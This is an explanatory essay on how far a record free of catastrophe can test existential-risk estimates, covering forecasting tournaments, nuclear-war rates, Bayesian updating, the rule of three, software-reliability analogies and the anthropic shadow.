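# What a record without catastrophe can show about existential-risk estimates

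## What is being checked, and why is it hard?

An existential catastrophe is an event that would end humanity or permanently destroy most of its prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, called a risk existential if its bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord uses a similar idea in *The Precipice*. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ord thinks such a catastrophe could be extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a permanent dystopia.

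No existential catastrophe has happened, but researchers have published many estimates of the probability of one. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, collected 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard, including some claims about disasters short of extinction. They think the field needs such numbers to set priorities among risks and to trade one risk against another. The estimates are hard to check because nobody has been able to compare any of them with the event it describes.

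The term "existential-risk metric" will cover any number or rating meant to track the chance of an existential catastrophe.

### Existential and global catastrophes

A disaster can be global and very large without being existential. Bostrom calls such disasters endurable, by which he does not mean acceptable. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be horrible, but humanity could eventually recover from it. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 3 to 6% of the world's population. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of medieval Europe's population, but European civilisation continued.

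The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, defined catastrophe and extinction numerically. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, a catastrophe kills more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction means a population below 5,000. With about eight billion people alive, a catastrophe could leave some seven billion survivors. Even so, Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that perhaps nothing in recorded history has met this definition of catastrophe.

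### The forms a metric takes

Many existential-risk estimates give the probability of an event by a certain date. The tournament brought together experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods, usually two years or less. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups argued for four months, with prizes for persuasion, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views.

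Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 is hard to compare with the superforecasters' 1%, because it includes collapse and dystopia as well as extinction and covers twenty more years. Some of the gap comes from these differences and some from real disagreement, but we can't tell from the headline numbers how much comes from each.

Other metrics are hazard rates, meaning the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who began studying nuclear risk in the 1980s, puts the risk of full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year. In Hellman and Cerf (2021), *An existential discussion*, he argues that 10% a year is too high because nuclear deterrence has lasted about sixty years without any use of the weapons in war. He considers 0.1% too low because it implies that present policies could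 continue for about a thousand years, a period in which he would expect about ten crises on the scale of Cuba in 1962 and a hundred lesser ones. He therefore settles on 1%, by which he means anything from roughly 0.3 to 3%.

A metric can also be a score or a threshold with no probability attached. The Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has maintained since 1947, expresses the danger of global disaster as time left before midnight. Two minutes to midnight means more danger than four, but not necessarily twice as much. AI developers set thresholds of dangerous capability at which a system needs stronger safeguards. Checking a score against events requires an assumption about how the score relates to the hazard rate. The least demanding assumption is that a worse score goes with a higher rate.

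If the yearly rate of catastrophe stays constant, it can be converted into the probability of a catastrophe by a given date, and vice versa. With a yearly rate *h*, the probability of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*. Hellman (2012) calculates in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* that 1% a year gives about 63% over a century. By the same formula, Ord's estimate of one in six over a century corresponds to about 0.18% a year.

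But the assumption of a constant rate often fails. The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was 0.01% by 2030, 0.3% by 2050 and 1% by 2100. Those figures imply a yearly rate roughly ten times higher after 2030 than before it. A forecaster who expects most of the danger to come late also expects the early years to be quiet, so a quiet start is very weak evidence against the forecast.

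### Validation, calibration and Bayes's rule

Validation means checking a metric against something other than the reasoning that produced it. Beard and colleagues describe a case from the debate over gain-of-function research, which gives influenza viruses new abilities in the laboratory. Two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the chance that such work would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Both calculations may have been arithmetically correct, but the model gave no way to tell which inputs were right.

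The wording of a question can matter almost as much. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed to a survey of the general public in which estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. It is unclear how much the wording affects experts or superforecasters, though one of the institute's employees guessed that the effect would be smaller. Without something outside the survey to compare the answers with, there is no way to tell which wording produces more accurate estimates.

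The usual outside check on ordinary forecasts is calibration, which means that the stated probabilities match how often the events happened across a set of forecasts. If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about thirty of them. Calibration is a property of the whole set, so neither rain nor sunshine on one of those days would show that the forecaster was wrong.

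The calibration test fits most naturally with what Beard and colleagues call the frequentist notion of probability, which ties probabilities to the observed frequencies of events. On the Bayesian notion a probability is a degree of belief, which a person starts with and then revises as evidence comes in. Most work on existential risk uses the Bayesian notion, since frequencies are not to be had. Bayes's rule governs the revision, and its simplest form uses odds:

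odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose one neighbour says the morning bus is late half the time, another says one day in ten, and a newcomer finds them equally credible, so the starting odds are 1 to 1. If the bus is late the next morning, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.1, or 5, and the odds move to 5 to 1 in favour of the first neighbour. If the bus is on time, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.9, and the odds move to 5 to 9, a mild shift towards the second.

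So an event and its absence can differ greatly in how much they should change people's beliefs. By the same rule, when the evidence is about equally probable under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and beliefs barely change. Beard and colleagues argue that in most sciences the choice of starting belief matters little, because evidence eventually outweighs it, but evidence about existential risk is so sparse that much of the conclusion depends on the starting belief.

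### Rarity, uniqueness and selection

The astronomer Carl Sagan, quoted by Beard and colleagues, said that apocalyptic predictions cannot be verified by experiment, "at least not more than once". His joke combines several difficulties that need different remedies.

When an event is rare, there are few cases to count, or none. Crashes of large passenger aircraft are rare, but safety analysts can still measure how often they happen because airlines operate so many flights. If one flight in five million crashed, thirty million flights would produce about six crashes. More exposure, meaning more time or use during which the event could have happened, makes up for rarity. Investigators can also examine each wreck, and people who were not on board are still alive to count the crashes.

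An event is unique if it can happen at most once. A particular presidential election is unique, though elections are neither rare nor deadly. Suppose one forecaster gives the eventual winner a 70% chance and another gives 50%. Everybody sees the result, and it favours the first forecaster by a likelihood ratio of 1.4. This is weak evidence, and nobody can rerun the election to get more. The best anyone can do is place the election in a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a frequency, and defend the choice of that class.

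Selection means that the evidence has passed through a filter. Suppose a researcher interviews a thousand people aged 100 or more. All of them survived their eighties, but the researcher would be badly wrong to conclude that people in their eighties seldom die. This error is survivorship bias, which means treating cases that survived a filter as typical of all cases. It arises here even though millions of people die in their eighties, so these deaths are neither rare nor unique. Interviewing ten thousand centenarians would mislead just as much. A civil register of births and deaths corrects the bias because it includes those who died.

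Human extinction would leave no one to record it or to study the record. When evidence is filtered because someone must exist to collect it, the result is called an observation selection effect. Beard and colleagues warn that the historical record may omit some events for this reason, and they call this omission an "anthropic shadow". Researchers disagree about how much such a filter should change an estimate.

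Extinction involves all of these obstacles, but other disasters involve only some of them. A permanent dystopia could by definition happen only once, but people would be alive to record it, whether or not they could tell it was permanent. A full-scale nuclear war has never happened, so the obstacle of rarity fully applies, but such a war could in principle happen twice and might well leave survivors. Hellman's 1% can therefore be checked in ways that an extinction forecast can't. It is also not a probability of extinction, since people might survive the war.

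### Two assessors

We can see what any proposed check can achieve by testing it on the estimates of two invented assessors. Both assume that the chance of an existential catastrophe is constant from year to year. Assessor A puts it at 1% a year, and Assessor B puts it at 0.1%.

Their disagreement is realistic in size. A's figure matches Hellman's for nuclear war, and B's is the one he rejects as too low. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* gives an estimate between them, about 0.38% a year. The chance of the catastrophe happening within the natural lifetime of a child born today is more than 50% if A is right and a little under 10% if B is. In his 2012 handout, Hellman compares such risks with skydiving. A's rate corresponds to about three jumps a day, and B's to about two a week.

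Hellman regards even B's rate as unacceptably high, at least for nuclear war. His co-author Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, doubts that the numbers are needed. Cerf argues that any positive risk of a global nuclear exchange is unacceptable, and that people who dislike an estimate will dispute it or twist it. Hellman replies in effect that vague claims are worse. One former US defence secretary thought the country would need its nuclear deterrent more or less permanently, while another thought that nuclear weapons combined with human fallibility would destroy nations. As long as both spoke in generalities, nobody could tell who was right. This is a good argument for stating a number, but a number can settle the disagreement only if there is some way to check it afterwards. Hellman concedes that nobody can tell 1% a year from 2%, but A and B are easier to tell apart because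 they differ by a factor of ten.

To distinguish between A and B, we need an observation that they give clearly different probabilities, and that somebody could make whichever of them was right. A catastrophe meets the first condition, since a year in which it happened would favour A by 10 to 1, but if it were extinction, nobody would be left to revise the odds. A year without a catastrophe is easy to observe, but A gave it a probability of 99% and B 99.9%, so one such year favours B only slightly.

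The alternative is to examine the reasons for the two rates, because A and B may disagree about events that happen more often than the catastrophe itself. For nuclear war, suppose that both accept Hellman's expectation of about 110 serious crises in a thousand years, and that war comes only through such crises. A's rate then requires about one crisis in eleven to end in full-scale war, and B's about one in 110. Evidence on how close past crises came to war could help in choosing between these fractions, provided it was independent of the judgements that produced the two rates.

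## How much does a run of years without catastrophe show?

Assessor A puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe at 1%, and Assessor B puts it at 0.1%. One year without a catastrophe is only weak evidence for B's estimate over A's, but about eighty such years have passed since the first nuclear weapons, and together they are stronger evidence. To work out how much stronger, we can assume for now that someone would have been around to count the years whether or not a catastrophe happened. Extinction would leave no one to count them, but it is easier to judge how much that weakens the evidence once we know how strong the evidence would be otherwise.

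### What eighty clean years rule out

If the chance of catastrophe in a year is *p*, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − *p*. If *p* stays the same and each year's outcome is independent of the others, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of eighty years without catastrophe is therefore 0.99^80, or about 45%, under A and about 92% under B. The likelihood ratio is a little over 2 in favour of B.

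The record since 1945 favours B over A by about 2 to 1. Seeing a coin land heads once is equally strong evidence that it has two heads, because a two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair one does so half the time. Few people would accuse someone of cheating after one head. Someone who found A and B equally credible in 1945 would now be about 67% confident in B, and would need about 330 years without catastrophe, counted from 1945, to reach odds of 20 to 1.

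We can also ask how high the yearly chance could be before eighty clean years became surprising. By convention a result is surprising if its probability is below 5%, so we set (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which leaves

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/*n* is the upper 95% bound. Any rate above the bound would have produced a clean record less than one time in twenty. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it for surgeons who were reporting no deaths from keyhole operations. The paper recommends the rule for series of more than thirty patients.

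Hanley and Lippman-Hand's main example is a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent had caused none in its first 167 patients, but that record doesn't show that it was safer. The upper bound on its risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. If the new agent were as dangerous as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no serious reactions in 167 patients.

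For eighty years without catastrophe, the bound is 3.7% a year. That excludes the figure of 10% a year for nuclear war, which Hellman rejected, but it is far too high to exclude A or to distinguish A from B. Excluding every rate above 0.1% a year would take 3,000 years without catastrophe, and excluding every rate above 0.01% would take 30,000. Humanity has existed for some 200,000 years, but that record is evidence about natural hazards, not about those that arrived with modern technology.

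Counting in smaller units doesn't lower the bound on the yearly chance. Eighty years contain about 29,000 days, so the bound on the daily chance is about 1 in 10,000, and multiplying that by 365 gives 3.7% a year again. Dividing the record among places doesn't lower the overall bound either. If fifty laboratories have each worked for forty years without starting a pandemic, the bound is 0.15% per laboratory per year, but for all fifty together it is 7.5% a year, which is 3 divided by 40.

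### A bound is not an estimate

The figure of 3.7% is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the record, but the calculation doesn't show that this rate is likely. Drug regulators face the same difficulty. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance calls for the rule of three when a side effect never appeared in the trials, even though the result can overstate how often the side effect happens.

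Adding up bounds makes the overstatement worse. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because its overestimates compound when a calculation combines several probabilities. Suppose none of ten kinds of existential catastrophe has happened in eighty years. Each has an upper bound of 3.7% a year, and the ten bounds sum to 37%. But the same eighty years were free of all ten, so the upper bound on their total risk is still 3.7% a year.

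A pessimistic input can also produce a falsely reassuring output. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) describe the case of Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them. She was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The higher the test's false-positive rate, the less likely it was that she was ill, but the test had not yet given a false positive from which to estimate that rate. The rule of three put it at no more than 3 in 13,000, and using that supposedly cautious figure made the chance that Casey was ill less than 2%. Using their best estimate of the rate made it 5.3%. They conclude that an analyst should be "candid" about the whole range of possible rates instead of "conservative" about one of them.

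### The starting belief does much of the work

To estimate *p*, we need a prior, which is a starting belief about how likely each possible value of *p* is. The oldest proposal, from the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Under this prior, the chance of another success after *n* successes in *n* trials is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. After eighty years without catastrophe, the chance of another such year is 81/82, so the chance of catastrophe next year is about 1.2%.

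That prior gives a 50% chance that *p* is above one half, so somebody who held it in 1945 would have expected catastrophe within a year or two. Winkler and colleagues point out that other priors that seem equally neutral give very different answers when nothing has happened. For the contrast agent, varying the prior within one standard family gave upper bounds from 1.8% down to almost zero. These priors usually give fairly similar answers when some events have happened, but with no events, the data do not offset the weight a prior puts near zero.

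Another option is to treat every order of magnitude as equally likely, so that a rate between 1% and 10% gets the same weight as one between 0.01% and 0.1%. This seems natural for existential risk, where published estimates differ by orders of magnitude, but the assessor has to choose a lowest rate to consider. Without one, the orders of magnitude go down forever and their combined weight is infinite. The software reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that such a prior gives no usable prediction when there have been no failures. After eighty years without catastrophe, the chance of one next year is 0.14% if the lowest rate is one in a million a year, and 0.08% if it is one in a billion. The assessor can't tell from those eighty years which lowest rate is right.

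Some people would also give weight to the possibility that the catastrophe cannot happen at all. Suppose somebody puts half their belief there and spreads the other half evenly over all possible annual probabilities, as Laplace did. The clean record has a probability of 1 if the catastrophe is impossible, but only 1/81 under Laplace's prior. The odds therefore move to 81 to 1, and this person is now about 99% sure that the catastrophe is impossible. The result is this strong because Laplace's prior is an implausible alternative. The same record favours impossibility by only 2.2 to 1 over A's 1% a year, and by less than 1.1 to 1 over B's 0.1%.

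The table gives the chance of catastrophe in the next year for five priors, all after the same eighty clean years.

| Starting belief | Chance of catastrophe next year |
|---|---|
| Every yearly chance from 0 to 1 equally likely (Laplace) | 1.2% |
| Another standard "neutral" prior, due to the statistician Harold Jeffreys | 0.6% |
| Half on A, half on B | 0.4% |
| Every order of magnitude equally likely, down to one in a million | 0.14% |
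| Half on "it cannot happen", half on Laplace's prior | 0.015% |

The highest figure is about eighty times the lowest.

Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior on existing knowledge instead of trying to make it neutral. For the contrast agent, they start from the old agent's risk of 0.15% and assume 95% confidence that the new agent is at most five times as dangerous. After 167 patients without a reaction, their estimate for the next patient is 0.022%. This is more sensible than 1.8%, but still disputable. The estimate has fallen sevenfold, even though such a run would occur 78% of the time at the old agent's risk. Their prior puts most of its weight very close to zero, so it behaves rather like a belief that the reaction hardly ever happens. They could also start from an old agent's known risk, whereas for existential risk there is no earlier civilisation with a known rate of catastrophe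 to start from.

### The same problem in safety-critical software

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear reactors faced this problem decades ago, with more data. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a fleet of a thousand aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years. The problem is how to know whether a program meets the requirement.

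They consider a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half. So a program that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for another thousand, and a program must be tested for a billion hours to have an even chance of running for a billion more. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach a similar conclusion from the standard statistics of life testing, in which engineers run copies of a system until a chosen number have failed. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, they calculate that testing a single copy would take more than 1.1 million years, on average, to produce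 one failure. Testing ten thousand copies at once would still take 114 years.

After eighty years without an existential catastrophe, the formula gives a 50% chance of another eighty without one, and a 56% chance of a catastrophe in the next century. The 56% is far above Ord's one in six, or the tournament experts' median of 6% for extinction by 2100. Those lower estimates may well be right, but something other than the record must explain why they are so much lower.

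Littlewood and Strigini consider whether a stronger prior could fill the gap. In their example, an assessor wants to conclude, after a thousand hours without failure, that the program has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. The assessor must already have given it a 46% chance before the test, so the thousand hours added only four percentage points. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who ends up trusting such a program must have trusted it at the start.

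This is slightly too strong as a general rule. People can learn a lot from survival, but only if they seriously expected not to survive. A clean record can multiply our confidence in any claim by at most 1 divided by the probability we gave the record beforehand. Their assessor thought the program had a 92% chance of passing the test, so they could learn little from a pass. An assessor who gave it an even chance could have doubled their confidence, from 25% to 50%. The newcomer torn between A and B gave eighty clean years a probability of about 69%, so the record could raise their confidence in any claim by a factor of 1.5 at most.

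Software engineers have found ways to work within this limit. Littlewood and Strigini report that aviation certifiers declined to set a numerical target for software errors and asked for good engineering practice instead. Under guidelines for the British nuclear industry, nobody could assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plant designers had to provide other protection as well. Numbers are still useful for more modest levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

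An engineer can also run many copies of a program at once, and can run some programs faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system which takes in only one input a month could be tested to the one-in-a-billion level in sixteen days. Neither option exists for existential risk, because there is only one human civilisation and it can't be sped up.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

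If so much depends on the prior, an assessor might prefer to state only the part of it they can defend. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software safety, allows this. The assessor states a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some level. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes how the assessor then takes every prior consistent with that belief, updates each one on the evidence, and reports the most pessimistic result.

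Suppose an assessor says only that they are 90% confident that the yearly chance of catastrophe is no more than 0.1%. Before any evidence, the worst prior consistent with that statement puts the other 10% on certain disaster, which makes the chance of catastrophe in the coming year about 10%. Eighty years without catastrophe rule out certain disaster. The worst prior is now one that puts 90% on a yearly chance of exactly 0.1% and 10% on a yearly chance of about 1.4%, which is high enough to raise the overall estimate but low enough that eighty years could plausibly pass without a catastrophe. Updating that prior on the eighty years gives a 0.15% chance of catastrophe next year.

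This is much lower than Laplace's 1.2%, and the assessor didn't have to invent a complete prior. But it depends on the assessor's 90% confidence in the limit. With 50% confidence in the same limit, the worst case is 0.44%. With no stated confidence, the method gives no useful upper bound, because the permitted priors include some that put all their weight on near-certain disaster, and no evidence can shift weight to rates that a prior has excluded.

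So the assessor needs a reason for the initial confidence that does not come from the clean record. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies the method to robots, with an assessor who has a stated confidence that the robot will never fail catastrophically, or that its chance of doing so is below a given figure. The robot's designers can point to a rigorous development process to justify that confidence. For existential risk, the 90% would itself be a contested estimate of the risk.

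The simplest version of the method also assumes that the trials are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops that assumption and shows that when the prior evidence is weak, a longer run of successes can even make a conservative assessor less confident. Suppose one program has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each run, independently of the other runs. It has a 37% chance of completing a million runs. A second program is much worse, with a 10% chance of failing on any given run, but its runs all succeed or fail together, so it has a 90% chance of completing a million runs. A million successes therefore favour the worse program by about 2.4 to 1.

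Nobody thinks the outcomes of the years since 1945 were linked in quite this way. But those years shared leaders, weapons systems and institutions, so an assessor can't simply assume they were eighty independent trials.

### When the hazard changes

Everything so far assumes that the yearly chance stays the same. Most people who worry about existential risk think this chance has been rising. The superforecasters' medians also imply a steep rise after 2030.

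When the rate changes from year to year, the chance of a record without catastrophe is e^(−*H*), where *H* is the total hazard (the sum of the rates over all the years). The rule of three then implies that *H* is at most about 3, but the record doesn't show how *H* is divided between the past and the present.

Take an extreme case in which the hazard doubles every year. If today's rate is *h*, it was *h*/2 a year ago, *h*/4 the year before that, and so on. The sum over the whole past, with the rate rising smoothly, is

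*h* / ln 2 ≈ 1.44*h*

In that case, all of history carried only as much risk as 1.44 years at today's level, so it makes almost no difference whether the record began in 1945 or in the Stone Age. If Assessor A puts today's risk at 1% a year and Assessor B puts it at 0.1%, the whole record favours B by 1.01 to 1.

If the doubling continues, the coming year will carry as much hazard as all the years before it combined. The clean record therefore rules out, at the usual 95% level, only forecasts of a 95% or higher chance of catastrophe in the coming year.

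The more slowly the risk has grown, the more the record shows about its level today. For each growth rate, the table gives the number of catastrophe-free years at today's risk level that would provide as much evidence as the actual eighty, and the highest yearly chance of catastrophe today that the record does not rule out at the 95% level.

| Hazard | Equivalent years at today's level | Upper bound on today's yearly chance |
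|---|---|---|
| Constant | 80 | 3.7% |
| Doubles every 40 years | 43 | 6.7% |
| Doubles every 20 years | 27 | 10% |
| Doubles every 10 years | 14 | 19% |
| Doubles every 5 years | 7 | 34% |
| Doubles every year | 1.4 | 87% |

If the hazard has instead halved every twenty years since the 1940s, the same eighty years count as about 430 years at today's level, and the bound falls to 0.7%. So someone who believes the early Cold War was the most dangerous time can draw more comfort from the record than someone who thinks the danger is growing. But the record can't show which of them is right, because when there have been no catastrophes, any history of rising or falling hazard fits well as long as the total hazard is small. Butler and Finelli similarly point out that if software's chance of failure changes over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment, which takes even more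 testing than the already impossible amount needed for a constant chance.

It helps to know why a hazard is growing. If laboratory accidents become more common only because there are more experiments, the chance per experiment may be constant, and we can apply the rule of three to experiments instead of years. But if the activity itself changes, the record of the old version may not apply to the new one. AI models, which developers replace every few months, are an example. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in software repairs. An attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault might be, so the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program is to run it for a long time again. A technology that arrives this year has no record, and eighty years without a catastrophe from other causes cannot substitute for one.

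### Shared causes and safeguards

People seldom rely on the record alone. More often, they argue that a catastrophe would happen only if several safeguards all failed, and that the chance of this is tiny because each one rarely fails. The clean record then seems to confirm that conclusion.

Multiplying the safeguards' separate chances of failure is correct only if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli examine this reasoning in systems that run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and let the versions vote. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, two versions will fail together about once in ten billion hours. But if a shared weakness makes them fail together once in ten million hours, a test lasting a hundred years would most likely not reveal it. Testers who assumed independence would conclude that the system was hundreds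 of times safer than it was.

Shared weaknesses are common, even among teams that work separately. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version gets an input wrong, another is more likely to get it wrong too.

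The same thing could happen to safeguards against catastrophe. Suppose there are two, and each fails in 1% of years. If they are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.01%. But if a severe international crisis occurs in 0.5% of years and disables both, the true risk is at least fifty times higher. There would still be a 67% chance of eighty years without catastrophe, compared with 99% if the safeguards were independent. Such a record is only 1.5 times as likely if the safeguards are independent, so it is very weak evidence against an error of that size.

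The record also comes from a period when the safeguards were working. Littlewood and Strigini warn that past performance predicts future performance only if future conditions resemble those of the test, and that nobody knows how to work out a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. Eighty years without nuclear war are therefore much weaker evidence about a world that has given up some of its deterrence, treaties and hotlines between governments than about one that has kept them.

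The record also cannot show whether the safeguards were needed. Suppose that in one world, a threat capable of ending civilisation arises in 10% of years, and the safeguards stop 99% of these threats. In another, such a threat arises in 0.1% of years, and the safeguards are useless. The yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.1% in both worlds, so eighty years without catastrophe are equally probable in both, and the likelihood ratio is 1. If governments dismantled the safeguards, the yearly chance would rise to 10% in the first world and stay at 0.1% in the second.

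## Why might survivors' records understate the risk?

Eighty years without a catastrophe favour Assessor B's lower rate over Assessor A's by about 2 to 1, assuming that someone would have been alive to count them whatever happened. That assumption is false for human extinction, and some researchers think that survivors who rely on their own history will underestimate the danger.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) contains the fullest statement of this view. The title refers to the catastrophes that no observer could find in their own past. The paper deals mainly with natural hazards, such as asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions, whose frequency scientists estimate from traces in the ground.

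### One possible catastrophe

The simplest model, which first appeared in Ćirković (2007), *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, has one possible catastrophe in one stretch of the past. The catastrophe happens with probability *P*, and if it happens, humanity survives with probability *Q*. Both papers use the example of an eruption on the scale of Toba, a supervolcano in Sumatra that erupted about 74,000 years ago. They assume a 50% chance of such an eruption in a million years (*P*) and a 10% chance that humanity would survive it (*Q*).

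Of a thousand planets like Earth, each with these odds, 500 would have the eruption, and the inhabitants would survive on 50 of those. The other 500 planets would have no eruption. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. Observers who took that frequency as the chance of an eruption would estimate 9%, when the true chance is 50%.

Bayes's rule gives the general formula. The probability that the catastrophe happened, given that we exist, is

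*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

The top line is the chance that the catastrophe happened and people survived it. The bottom line is the total chance that people exist now, either because there was no catastrophe (1 − *P*) or because they lived through one (*PQ*). The result is never higher than *P*. Dividing *P* by it gives what the 2010 paper calls the overconfidence parameter:

(1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*

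With *P* at 0.5 and *Q* at 0.1, this comes to 5.5, which Ćirković and colleagues conclude is the ratio of the real probability to the survivors' estimate. For a rare event the factor is close to 1/*Q*, or about ten with a 10% chance of survival. The factor grows without limit as *Q* falls towards zero. With *P* still at 0.5 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving the eruption, it would be about 500. For events that would certainly kill everyone, they think we should place "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

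The same reasoning would weaken the evidence for B. If nobody can survive the catastrophe, anyone who looks back over the years since 1945 will find no catastrophe, whether the rate is A's or B's, and the likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1. If people have a 10% chance of surviving each catastrophe, the ratio is 1.08. These figures take our survival as given rather than counting it as evidence about the risk. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) rejects this approach.

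### Several possible disasters

Earth's history contains many occasions for disaster, so Ćirković and colleagues extend the model to a number of occasions, *N*. On each occasion a disaster happens with probability *α*, and a disaster kills all observers with probability *β*. The chance that observers still exist after all *N* occasions is

(1 − *αβ*)^*N*

In the eruption example, with *α* at 0.5 and *β* at 0.9, only about 9% of planets still have observers after four occasions. The average number of eruptions across all planets is two, but among planets with observers it is only 0.36, which is again lower by a factor of 5.5.

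In this version, survivors can also learn something about how deadly the disasters are. A history without disasters provides no information about *β*, but if it contains several, they were probably not very deadly, because very deadly ones would probably have left nobody to find their traces. Someone who starts by treating every value of *β* as equally likely has an average estimate of 50%, and should lower it to 25% after finding two disasters in their past.

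### Timing and the crater record

These models don't account for when a disaster happened. Life seems to need tens of millions of years to recover from a mass extinction. People could be alive today if a huge impact had happened two billion years ago, but not if it had happened last week. Ćirković and colleagues therefore expect survivors to find fewer large disasters in their recent past than in their distant past, even if the true rate never changed.

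"Anthropic Shadow" plots the craters in the Earth Impact Database by age and size, and the chart shows almost no large, recent ones. The one clear exception is Chicxulub, a crater in Mexico made about 65 million years ago by an object between 10 and 20 km across. Most scientists blame that impact for the extinction of the dinosaurs. If a 100 km object had struck within the last million years, nobody would be here to find its trace, so the paper argues that the lack of such a trace is no evidence that these objects are rare.

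The case for an anthropic shadow depends on the model. The crater plot adds little support, because that part of the chart would look nearly empty even without any selection. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites an estimate that asteroids at least 5 km across hit Earth about once in six million years, so most periods of a million years would contain no such impact, whether or not anyone was alive to check. In *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, an online discussion of the 2010 paper, a reader who redrew the plot found an impact in the supposedly empty corner.

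### Which hazards might be in shadow

According to Ćirković and colleagues, the bias affects a hazard if it could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, if its true rate is uncertain enough, and if scientists estimate that rate mainly from traces on Earth. They name asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts (the most energetic explosions known), and extreme solar flares.

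Survivorship bias affects estimates of some risks more than others. Astronomers can reduce it for supernovae by counting those in other galaxies. A collision with a stray black hole would destroy Earth, but astronomers can estimate the chance of one from what they know about the Sun's neighbourhood, without using Earth's history. According to the paper, supervolcanoes are the best example of the bias. Volcanic activity may have caused the mass extinction of about 251 million years ago, which killed up to 96% of species on land other than bacteria, and the Toba eruption may have reduced humanity to about a thousand people.

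The claim about Toba is doubtful. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite archaeological evidence that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after the eruption. Most species of great ape also show no sign of a population collapse at the time, and people could have studied the question even if those apes had died out. This evidence removes the most vivid example of a narrow escape, but it doesn't refute the general argument.

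In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) estimates that the shadow shortens Earth's habitable future by a factor of ten to a hundred in most plausible cases, which still leaves at least millions of years. Turchin worries more that a catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a small human action could trigger it, with runaway global warming as the main example. The shadow alone doesn't support that conclusion. The hazard must also build up over time, like the strain in a geological fault, because a hazard with a constant rate is never overdue.

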